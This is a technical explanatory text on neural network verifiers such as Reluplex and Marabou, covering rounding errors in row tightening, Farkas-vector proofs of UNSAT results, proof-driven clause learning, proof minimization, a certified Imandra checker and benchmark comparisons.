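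## Rounding errors and proofs for derived bounds

Storing every improved bound is safe only if the bounds are correct. The soundness argument for row tightening assumes exact arithmetic, but most verifiers use floating-point numbers, which round almost every result. Katz and colleagues chose floating point for Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, since every pivot multiplies and divides fractions whose numerators and denominators may be very long.

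### How a rounded row cuts off a solution

Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits. The engine can lose most of them in one step when it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, as happens when a pivot substitutes one row into another. For example, (1 + 10⁻¹⁰) − 1 evaluates to 1.0000000827 · 10⁻¹⁰, which is correct to only about seven digits.

Suppose this happens in the small network on the way to the row y = 2·x1, with both ReLUs active. Just before the last pivot the row should read

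2·10⁻¹⁰ · x1 − 10⁻¹⁰ · y = 0,

but the coefficient of y is the result of the subtraction above. Dividing by it gives y = 1.99999983·x1, and since x1 is at most 1, the verifier derives y ≤ 1.99999983.

If the query is y ≥ 2 and x2 is limited to [0, 0.5], every input with x1 = 1 satisfies the query and makes both ReLUs active. In the active branch, however, the verifier finds a lower bound of 2 above an upper bound of 1.99999983 and closes the branch. The other branch has no solution, so the verifier reports UNSAT, and the user believes that a faulty network is safe. A wrong SAT answer does less harm, because anyone can run the network on the supposed counterexample and see that it does not satisfy the query.

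Further tightening spreads the error. Every equation that contains y now uses the wrong bound, and a weight of 10 makes the error ten times larger in the next variable. Repairing the row later does not remove the error. Even if the engine then derives the correct bound y ≤ 2, the verifier discards that bound because it is looser than the stored one. The wrong bound disappears only when the solver backtracks past the point where it was recorded.

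Rounding can cause errors in passes over the original equations even without any pivot. The earlier pair x1 − 2·x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1 has the solution x1 = 2/3 and x2 = 1/3, but double precision cannot represent 1/3 exactly. If both bounds of x2 reach the double nearest to 1/3, the first equation gives x1 = 0.66666666666666663 and the second gives x1 = 0.66666666666666674. A verifier that takes the upper bound of x1 from the first equation and the lower bound from the second wrongly finds a contradiction, because the lower bound exceeds the upper bound.

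An implementation can prevent this second kind of error by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This works for the original equations, whose coefficients are exactly the stored weights, but not for a pivoted row whose coefficients are already wrong.

### Reluplex's safeguards

Besides avoiding pivots on tiny coefficients, Reluplex checks its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots. The check uses the initial tableau, which no pivot has touched. Reluplex inserts the current values of the initially non-basic variables into the initial rows, computes what the initially basic variables should be, and compares the results with their current values:

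error = Σ | current value of x_i − value of x_i from its initial row |

If this sum exceeds 10⁻⁶, Reluplex rebuilds the tableau by starting from the initial rows and pivoting directly to the current set of basic variables. This usually takes far fewer pivots than the search did, so the new tableau contains less rounding error. Most of the experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

Katz and colleagues say that this check increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness, and the faulty row above shows why. With x1 = 1, the error in y is about 1.7·10⁻⁷, which is below the threshold. With x1 = 0, the check measures no error because the wrong coefficient is multiplied by 0. Row tightening uses the upper bound of x1, not its current value, so it derives the wrong bound in both cases.

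The rebuild, as Katz and colleagues describe it, replaces the tableau's coefficients but does not change the bounds, including those the verifier derived before the check failed. A cautious implementer would discard every bound derived from a pivoted row since the last successful check, but some wrong bounds could still remain because the check can miss errors.

### One vector for each bound

In 2022, Isac and colleagues built a version of Marabou that produces proofs. The verifier still rounds, but it records how each bound follows from the original equations, and a separate proof checker repeats the derivation.

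The record is a list of multipliers, one for each original equation, called a Farkas vector after a classical lemma on systems of linear inequalities. Rounding errors in the multipliers can make a valid proof fail, but they cannot make a checker that calculates exactly accept an invalid one, because multiplying the equations by any numbers and adding them up gives an equation that every solution satisfies. For the query y ≥ 2 above, which has a solution, no multipliers would pass.

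The method distinguishes ground bounds, which come from the query, a case split or a recorded lemma, from dynamic bounds, which row tightening derives during the search. Storing a proof for every tightening would take too much memory, so the verifier keeps only two vectors per variable, w_l(x) for its current lower bound and w_u(x) for its current upper bound, and overwrites each vector when its bound changes.

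For the 610 main variables and 305 original equations of a collision-avoidance network, the vectors hold 2 × 610 × 305 numbers, about 372,000, however many bounds the verifier derives. (The equations that splits add in this version make the vectors somewhat longer.)

All vectors start at zero, because a ground bound needs no derivation. When the verifier tightens the upper bound of x_i with a row x_i = Σ c_j · x_j, it updates the vector as follows:

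```
new w_u(x_i) =  Σ c_j · w_u(x_j) over positive c_j
              + Σ c_j · w_l(x_j) over negative c_j
              + coef(row)
```

The signs select the same bounds as in row tightening. For a lower bound, w_u and w_l are swapped. The last term, coef(row), contains the multipliers that produce the row from the original equations, with the row written as Σ c_j · x_j − x_i = 0. If the row is an original equation in this form, coef(row) is 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere.

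The engine can read the multipliers for a tableau row directly from that row. Isac and colleagues prove that they are the coefficients of the auxiliary variables, provided that each original equation has its own auxiliary variable. In the earlier row x1 = ½p + ½q + ½e1 + ½e2, the multipliers are the coefficients of e1 and e2, both ½, apart from a sign that depends on how the equations are written.

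### The toy network, step by step

The toy network of Isac and colleagues from the earlier sections, with x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1], has five equations in the branch where both ReLUs are active:

```
1.  x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
2.  −2·f1 − b2 = 0
3.  f2 − y = 0
4.  b1 − f1 = 0        (first ReLU active)
5.  b2 − f2 = 0        (second ReLU active)
```

Three tightenings lead to the contradiction:

| Equation | Derived bound | Vector for that bound |
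|---|---|---|
| 1 | b1 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 4 | f1 ≥ 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | b2 ≤ −2 · 1 = −2 | −2 · (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

When the verifier made the second ReLU active in a split, it set b2 ≥ 0, which contradicts b2 ≤ −2. To prove the contradiction, the verifier subtracts the vector for the lower bound of b2 from the vector for its upper bound. The lower bound is a ground bound with a zero vector, so the result is the upper bound's vector, (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0).

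A checker needs only this vector, the equations and the ground bounds. It multiplies and adds:

```
−2 · (x1 − x2 − b1) + 1 · (−2·f1 − b2) − 2 · (b1 − f1)
   = −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2
```

This expression equals 0 in any solution. But x1 is at least 2, x2 at most 1 and b2 at least 0, so the expression is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. The checker never receives the intermediate bounds on b1 and f1, and both variables have cancelled out.

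The proof tree has two other leaves. If the first ReLU is inactive, then b1 ≤ 0, but equation 1 still gives b1 ≥ 1. The vector is (−1, 0, 0), which has only three entries because neither split equation exists in that branch. If the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, then f2 = 0, but the query requires f2 ≥ 0.25. These two ground bounds conflict, so the proof consists only of the variable f2.

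In the leaf where both ReLUs are active, simplex can reach the same contradiction without deriving any bounds. It stops with x1 = 2, x2 = 1 and b2 = −2 in the row b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2, which implies b2 ≤ −2. The lemma of Isac and colleagues from the first section shows that every UNSAT answer from simplex is such a conflict between a lower and an upper bound. The verifier can therefore produce a proof for every leaf, whether row tightening or simplex closed it.

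### Why a long chain fits into one vector

Even if the verifier derived b2's bound from f1's, f1's from b1's, and so on through a hundred steps, the last vector would still refer directly to the ground bounds. This follows by induction on the number of steps.

The claim is that the vector for a derived upper bound on x_j yields an expression that equals x_j in every solution and whose largest value within the ground bounds is no greater than the derived bound. With a zero vector, that expression is x_j itself. To derive a new upper bound on x_i, we replace each x_j in the row with its expression for the upper bound if c_j is positive, or for the lower bound if c_j is negative. The resulting sum equals x_i in every solution. Its largest value cannot exceed the sum of its terms' separate largest values, which is the bound the verifier derived. The update formula performs this replacement on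 the multipliers.

The length of a vector depends on the number of equations, not on the history of the search. After twenty passes over the two-equation example, each bound still has a vector of two entries.

The combined expression can prove a tighter bound than the verifier derived, because terms may cancel when the expressions are added. In the small network with both ReLUs active, the original equations give only y ≤ 3, but the vector for that bound combines them into y = 2·x1, which proves y ≤ 2. A verifier could tighten bounds by recomputing them from their vectors, though multiplying out one vector can take 13,000 multiplications in a collision-avoidance network, and the result cannot be tighter than the LP bound.

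The same property makes vectors reusable after a split. In an example from Isac and colleagues, a vector proves that a variable is at most u(x) − l(z), which is 4 − 1 = 3. If a later split lowers the upper bound of x to 2, the unchanged vector proves a bound of 1. Ground bounds only tighten down the tree, so each branch can reuse its parent's vectors.

### What the proof covers

The complete proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. At each split, the new bounds become ground bounds and their vectors are reset to zero. The ReLU rules need separate treatment because, in general, no combination of linear equations implies them. For example, when the verifier derives b ≤ 5 from f ≤ 5, it can store the vector for f ≤ 5 and the name of the rule as a lemma. The bound b ≤ 5 then counts as a ground bound in later derivations.

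The checker goes through the tree, confirms that each pair of branches covers both phases of a ReLU, checks the lemmas against a fixed list of rules, and multiplies out the vector at each leaf. It performs no pivots or divisions.

The proof does not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before proof production starts. The checker accepts the resulting bounds without checking them, so it would miss an error made in that stage. To cover preprocessing as well, an implementer can give the checker the original query and record the preprocessing tightenings in the proof.

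Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 collision-avoidance networks with four properties each. Of the 180 queries, 113 were UNSAT, and their proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed at 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. Every leaf passed for 97 of the 113 queries. Most of the other 16 had only a few failures, but one had many, which Isac and colleagues suspect came from numerical problems in the query itself, such as very small coefficients.

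A failed check means that the vector does not prove a contradiction, but the leaf may still have no solution. All 77 leaves were therefore passed to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which found each one UNSAT in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers had been correct and only the proofs were faulty. SMT solvers are known to perform badly on whole verification queries, but single leaves are much easier, so a verifier can use an SMT solver to repair its proofs.

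On average, producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries. These figures come from a version of Marabou with several bound-tightening components switched off because they could not yet produce proofs. The figures don't include the effect of going without those components, which may matter more than the 5.7% for hard queries.

### From a contradiction to the splits behind it

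A proof of a contradiction also shows which splits caused it. Reluplex's conflict analysis and the split labels from the previous section already let a solver undo several splits at once. A Farkas vector can identify the responsible splits more precisely, because a variable that cancels out no longer contributes its splits.

To find the splits a proof depends on, the solver multiplies out the proof's vector to get a coefficient for each variable. The proof uses the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. Each of these ground bounds came from the query, a split or a lemma, and the solver can examine a lemma's vector in the same way. The proof also depends on a split if it uses an equation that the split added. In the toy network's vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), the fourth entry shows that the proof depends on the first ReLU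 being active, and the bound b2 ≥ 0 shows that it also depends on the second being active. Because the proof depends on both splits, the solver can undo only the latest one.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification*, use this information for the rest of the search as well. Their example network has three ReLUs, and the query asks for an output y of at most −1. The solver has assumed the second and third ReLUs inactive when it finds a contradiction, whose vector gives

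−f1 + b3 − 2·f2 − 4·f3 + 2·y = 0.

The left-hand side is at most −2, because y ≤ −1, b3 ≤ 0 and no ReLU output is negative. Only b3 ≤ 0 depends on a split, so the second ReLU is irrelevant and the solver records a conflict clause stating that the third ReLU must be active. It then skips every branch that assumes the third ReLU is inactive, including branches far from the one where it found the contradiction. Undoing several splits at once would not have produced this clause.

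Modern SAT solvers, which decide formulas of true-or-false variables, rely heavily on such clauses. In the new design, a SAT solver chooses the splits, and Marabou handles the equations and supplies the clauses. A trivial clause lists every split in the branch, whether or not the proof needs it. The table shows average running times in seconds for UNSAT queries.

| Configuration | Robot navigation | Collision avoidance |
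|---|---|---|
| Marabou without clause learning | 8.29 | 8,432 |
| Trivial clauses | 3.18 | not tested |
| Clauses from proofs | 2.34 | 2,806 |

On the robot navigation queries, even trivial clauses gave most of the speedup, and analysing the proofs reduced the remaining time by about a quarter. All clause-learning runs in the table also used two standard SAT techniques for choosing splits and restarting the search. Satisfiable queries in this set took slightly longer than before. On the collision-avoidance networks, the new design solved all 180 queries within 30 hours each, while the version without clauses solved 175. Trying to shorten the clauses further took more time than it saved.

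The baseline was again a reduced Marabou, without symbolic bound tightening or parallel search. In one test with narrow input ranges, where every query was UNSAT, the fully optimised Marabou was faster than the clause-learning version. Isac and colleagues suggest that symbolic bound tightening made it faster. Good bounds can prevent the splits that lead to a contradiction, so the solver doesn't have to reach it once before learning a clause that stops it from recurring.

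### Making the proofs smaller

Row tightening does not make a proof larger, because it overwrites its vectors, but every ReLU lemma keeps its own vectors. This was a serious problem in the experiments in Isac and colleagues' 2025 paper on proof minimization, where the proof-producing Marabou ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of the 180 collision-avoidance queries.

Many lemmas turn out to be unnecessary. Whenever the solver closes a leaf, the new method marks the lemmas whose bounds the leaf's vector uses, then the lemmas those depend on, and so on. Lemmas are numbered in order of discovery, and each may depend only on lower-numbered lemmas, which rules out circular proofs. After finishing a part of the tree, the solver deletes that part's unmarked lemmas.

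A second step removes lemmas that a proof uses but does not need. In the example above, the left-hand side is at most −2, but any negative upper bound would be enough. In the minimization paper, b3 ≤ 0 is a lemma, and the query's own bound is b3 ≤ 1. With that weaker bound, the left-hand side is still at most −1, so the proof works without the lemma. The algorithm sorts the lemmas by how much each lowers the left-hand side's maximum, then drops them starting with the smallest contribution, as long as the total contribution of the dropped lemmas stays within the available margin.

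The first step accounts for most of the savings on the collision-avoidance queries that all versions solved:

| | Original proofs | Unused lemmas removed | Unneeded lemmas removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors per proof | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 |
| Checking time | 66 s | 8.7 s | 7.8 s |
| Verification time | 266 s | 300 s | 295 s |

Removing unused lemmas also ended the memory failures. The number of UNSAT queries solved rose from 82 to 107, although 29 queries now reached the five-hour time limit. With the second step, 11 queries ran out of memory again, so the simpler method seems better on this benchmark when memory is limited. Across six benchmarks, the best-performing algorithm reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but increased verification time by 7% to 20%.

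The margin also has to absorb rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, rounded multipliers leave tiny coefficients on variables that should have cancelled. A contradiction with a margin of 2 easily holds despite them, but one with a margin of 10⁻¹² may not. Using up nearly all of the margin to drop one more lemma makes the proof more fragile, so an implementer should leave some of it unused.

### Proving the checker correct

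The original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. It is much simpler than the verifier, but a rounding or programming error could in principle make it accept an invalid proof.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues remove both risks with a checker written in Imandra, a theorem prover in which a user can write a program, run it, and prove theorems about it. Imandra calculates with numbers of unlimited precision, so the checker makes no rounding errors. The researchers also prove in Imandra that if the checker accepts a proof of UNSAT, the query at the root of the tree has no solution.

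Desmartin and colleagues published an earlier version in 2024, with proofs for the central mathematics and parts of the program, but not yet for the whole checker. It also shows how to check a single derived bound. Proving x ≤ a means proving that the equations and bounds have no solution with x > a, so the same kind of vector can certify both a lemma and a closed leaf.

On two benchmarks, the verified Imandra checker took on average between 4.56 and 4.76 times as long as the original verification and checking. A user could run the C++ checker during development and keep the verified one for final results. The theorem applies to the query that the checker receives, so the user still has to trust the translation of the network into equations and any earlier preprocessing.

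## What row tightening adds in working verifiers

Deriving bounds is worthwhile only if it saves the verifier more work than it takes. The published experiments on Reluplex and Marabou give some idea of the savings, but all of them combined row tightening with other techniques.

### Splitting on a tenth of the ReLUs

Katz and colleagues found bound derivation extremely useful in Reluplex. After the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, they often saw the derived bounds fix all the others as active or inactive. In a collision-avoidance network, that means about 30 nested splits instead of 300. A full tree of depth 30 has about a billion leaves, compared with about 10^90 for depth 300.

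The Reluplex results table is consistent with this rough figure. For each property, it gives the greatest depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks. These averages range from 21 to 69, or 7% to 23% of the ReLUs, and most branches must have closed much earlier. For example, the average greatest depth was 22 for one property with an intruder directly ahead. A full tree that deep has about four million leaves, but Reluplex needed only about 1,240 splits per network.

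It is unclear how much of this came from row tightening, and Katz and colleagues report no run with bound tightening switched off. Reluplex also used the ReLU rules, conflict analysis and simplex. After a split, a simple forward sweep over the original equations might have fixed many of the same ReLUs without using any pivoted row.

Their comparison with other solvers doesn't show what row tightening adds either. They gave each solver four hours per query on eight simple queries, all of which had solutions. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five, which required case splits. But the solvers differed in much more than their bounds. Tight bounds also help most with UNSAT answers, which require closing every branch, whereas a search for a solution can stop as soon as it finds one.

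### Marabou against ReluVal

In 2019, Marabou's developers compared it with ReluVal, a verifier that bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the network's inputs. They ran both on 180 collision-avoidance queries, using four cores and a one-hour limit. Marabou did better on some queries but generally did not outperform ReluVal. The developers concluded that Marabou needed more of the whole-network reasoning that was a key part of ReluVal's method.

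Reluplex derived bounds only from individual constraints, but Marabou already had some symbolic bound tightening when it was compared with ReluVal. The comparison therefore did not test row tightening alone against whole-network reasoning. The results also depended on the number of cores, and with 64 cores Marabou was faster than ReluVal on average.

For these tests, Marabou ran in a mode that splits a query's input region into four parts whenever the query exceeds its time limit. The limit was initially five seconds, and each split multiplied it by 1.5. The developers noted that solving all the parts often takes less time than solving the original query, because bound derivation works better on smaller regions.

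In the small network, splitting the range of x2 tightens the upper bound on y. If x2 lies between s and s + w, then p is at most 1 + s + w and q is at most 1 − s, so interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 2 + w. This bound is 3 over the full range of x2, 2.5 on each half and 2.25 on each quarter. The choice of input matters, because halving the range of x1 instead leaves the bound at 3 in the upper half.

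### A constraint that the tableau lacks

Whole-network reasoning can improve the bound on y without dividing anything. Before any split, interval arithmetic on the original equations gives f_p ≤ 2 and f_q ≤ 1, and therefore y ≤ 3. No other choice of rows can do better, as this assignment shows:

```
x1 = 1    x2 = 1    p = f_p = 2    q = 0    f_q = 1    a_q = 1    y = 3
```

The assignment satisfies every bound and every linear equation, including f_q = q + a_q. The LP bound of y is therefore 3, and row tightening can never go below it. The assignment violates only the ReLU constraint on q, which requires f_q = 0.

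The tableau contains no linear constraint that rules this assignment out, but the shape of the ReLU provides one. Between q = −1 and q = 1, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints, so f_q ≤ (q + 1)/2. For any undecided ReLU with b between l and u, the line is

f ≤ u · (b − l) / (u − l).

Such a constraint is called a linear relaxation. It holds for every solution, but it also allows some values that the ReLU does not. The verifier can use it to replace f_q, then substitute the equations for p and q:

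```
y = f_p + f_q
  ≤ p + (q + 1)/2
  = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2
  = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5
  ≤ 2.5
```

The bound improves because the verifier substitutes back to the inputs before using any intervals. If it put q ≤ 1 directly into the line, it would get f_q ≤ 1 and y ≤ 3 again. The true maximum is 2, and the remaining error of 0.5 comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU at q = 0.

A verifier could put the line into its tableau. Since q = f_q − a_q, the line is equivalent to f_q + a_q ≤ 1, so the encoder could add a variable s_q = f_q + a_q with an upper bound of 1. With suitable pivots, and without the variables fixed at 0, the row for y becomes

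y = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·s_q,

from which row tightening also gives 2.5.

The best line changes during the search. If the upper bound of q falls to 0.5, the line becomes f_q ≤ (q + 1)/3, which lowers the limit on f_q at q = 0 from 1/2 to 1/3. The old row is still valid but too loose, and replacing it would require adding an equation mid-search, which Marabou's simplex engine avoids. An analysis outside the tableau can recompute every line from the latest bounds.

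*Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), a tutorial by one of Marabou's developers, gives the tableau for a toy query with three ReLUs. Four of the tableau's seven rows are weighted sums and the other three have the form f = b + a, so it contains no relaxation lines. The row y = f2 + 2·f3 is enough to refute the query, because the query requires y = −1 and neither ReLU output can be negative.

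Substituting back through every layer takes more work than interval arithmetic. Judging from the layer sizes of a collision-avoidance network, bounding every neuron from both sides this way takes about 2.8 million multiplications, compared with 26,000 for an interval arithmetic pass over the original equations. Forming all the tableau rows takes a similar amount of work, at four million multiplications.

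### Combining rows with relaxation

Row tightening can give the forward analysis bounds derived from the query's output constraint, which that analysis does not otherwise use. Suppose the query on the small network is y ≥ 2.1. The relaxation gives y ≤ 2.5, which does not contradict the query. But solving y = f_p + f_q for f_q gives f_q ≥ 2.1 − 2 = 0.1, so the ReLU on q must be active. When the verifier repeats the forward analysis, it can replace the relaxation's line with the exact equation f_q = q. Substituting back then gives y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, as in the earlier pivoted row, which refutes the query without a split. The same two steps refute y ≥ 2.001, whereas passes over the original equations alone take about 500 rounds.

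In wide networks, a requirement on one output seldom directly fixes a ReLU as active or inactive. Row tightening can still derive bounds from the output requirement, a split or another constraint, and the forward analysis can then use those bounds to compute tighter linear relaxations. Marabou 2.0 allows this because its search and its network analysis exchange bounds.

### Marabou's current defaults

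DeepPoly, Marabou's default network analysis, uses linear relaxations and back-substitution as in the example above. DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as the search procedure. It is named after the "sum of infeasibilities", a standard optimization method that adds up all constraint violations and tries to reduce the total to 0.

Reluplex repairs violated ReLUs one at a time, whereas DeepSoI combines their violations into a single cost. The violation of one ReLU can be measured as the smaller of f and a, because at least one of them is 0 whenever the ReLU constraint holds. DeepSoI reduces the cost using random choices and an LP solver, either the native simplex engine or Gurobi, the option recommended in Marabou's README. If the cost reaches 0, the assignment is a solution. If the solver has to split, it chooses the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the cost. Wu and colleagues report that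 DeepSoI consistently outperformed Reluplex in their experiments.

When simplex minimizes a total violation, its final tableau is optimal for that total and may contain no row that gives the LP bound of an individual variable.

With these methods, Marabou came second in the 2023 neural network verification competition. It solved 594 queries, more than any other verifier that ran only on CPUs. The winner, α-β-CROWN, which relies on bound propagation and runs on GPUs, solved 721. Wu and colleagues write that Marabou falls especially far behind such verifiers on bigger networks, and they plan to add GPU support to its network analysis.

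### Whether Marabou still tightens tableau rows

Marabou 2.0 still tightens the original equations during preprocessing. The published descriptions are less clear about the tableau rows that appear during the search.

| Setup | Original equations | Tableau rows |
|---|---|---|
| Own simplex engine, producing proofs | Tightened before the search | Very likely tightened |
| Own simplex engine, default settings | Tightened before the search | Probably tightened, but unconfirmed |
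| Gurobi | Tightened before the search | No published sign of tightening |

The best evidence comes from the proof-producing mode of Marabou 2.0, which still updates its proof vectors while the solver runs, as row tightening requires. That mode lacks some of Marabou's features, so this evidence doesn't show what Marabou does by default.

To use row tightening with Gurobi, Marabou would have to request each tableau row from it, but Wu and colleagues mention only building the problem and calling the solver. In the 2026 tutorial, Isac lists three ways to keep the search tree small: delaying splits, choosing them well, and propagating bounds as linear expressions. Row tightening isn't on the list, though introductory slides could easily leave it out.

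The 2019 version had a class named RowBoundTightener for this step. Readers can check a particular build by finding that class, or its successor, in the code and logging whether it changes any bounds after a pivot.

### Better relaxations in 2026

In a May 2026 paper, Shmuel and Katz look for tighter bounds in better relaxations. A relaxation that treats each neuron separately leaves a gap like the one between 2.5 and 2 in the small network. Constraints that link several neurons can close it. One such constraint for this network is

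f_p + 2·f_q − q ≤ 2.

The left-hand side equals 2·x1 if q's ReLU is active and 2·x2 if it is inactive. Neither value can exceed 2. Solving the constraint for f_q and substituting back to the inputs gives y ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2, which is exact.

| Constraints used before any split | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| Original equations or any tableau rows | 3 |
| The same, plus one line for the ReLU on q | 2.5 |
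| The same, plus the constraint linking both neurons | 2 |

Computing such constraints for all neurons takes too long, so Shmuel and Katz do it for only a few. Their method, partial multi-neuron relaxation (PMNR), starts with DeepPoly and then selects two or three undecided neurons in one layer. PMNR would not find the constraint above, because p's phase is already fixed. For each combination of the selected neurons, it computes a bound under every possible set of phases and keeps the loosest, which is valid in all of them. Finally, it solves linear programs with Gurobi to tighten the bounds of individual neurons, and may repeat the process up to ten times.

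Shmuel and Katz illustrate the method with a network whose output must be negative to satisfy the query. DeepPoly gives the output a lower bound of −0.15, which does not rule out a negative output. Constraints on two neurons raise this bound to 0.1, so the query is UNSAT.

The experiments compare three versions of Marabou that differ only in the first round of bound tightening. One uses DeepPoly, one uses PMNR, and the third, PMNR-ALL, computes multi-neuron constraints for nearly all undecided neurons. All three use DeepPoly for the rest of the search. The 344 queries ask whether small changes to an image of a handwritten digit can change a network's output by more than a set amount. Each version had just under four hours per query. The table lists how many queries each version solved.

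| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | PMNR | PMNR-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| All | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

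(A leaky ReLU has a small positive slope for negative inputs instead of a flat piece.)

PMNR solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, a gain of 49%, but 65 of them came from a single network. PMNR-ALL solved all 36 queries on the network with products and softmax, but averaged 1.8 hours per query. DeepPoly was faster on many easy queries because the extra constraints weren't needed.

Shmuel and Katz also report that PMNR reduced the average solving time by 17%, but each version's average includes only the queries it solved. On the 14-layer network, the average was 16 seconds with DeepPoly and 1,321 seconds with PMNR, which solved three more queries. A version can look slower only because it solves harder queries, so the number of queries solved is the better measure.

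These results show how much starting a search with better bounds can help, even when the rest of the search is unchanged. They don't measure the effect of row tightening, because Shmuel and Katz did not vary it.

### Measuring row tightening alone

None of these experiments compares two otherwise identical verifiers with and without row tightening. The proof-producing version of Marabou comes closest to testing row tightening without symbolic bound tightening, but it also lacked other features of the full verifier.

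An implementer could run the missing experiment with three settings: no tightening of tableau rows, tightening of the pivot row only, and tightening of the pivot row with regular scans of the whole tableau. Preprocessing, DeepPoly and the simplex engine should stay the same in all three. UNSAT queries are the best test because a lucky early solution can't shorten them. The main measures are the number of splits and the total running time, since fewer splits don't help if deriving the bounds takes longer than the splits it avoids.

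Even a small change in a bound can lead the solver to choose different splits, and DeepSoI makes random choices as well, so each setting needs several runs with different random seeds. It would also be useful to check whether DeepPoly, given the same starting bounds, would have fixed each ReLU that a tableau row fixes. If it nearly always would, tightening tableau rows adds little to that verifier.
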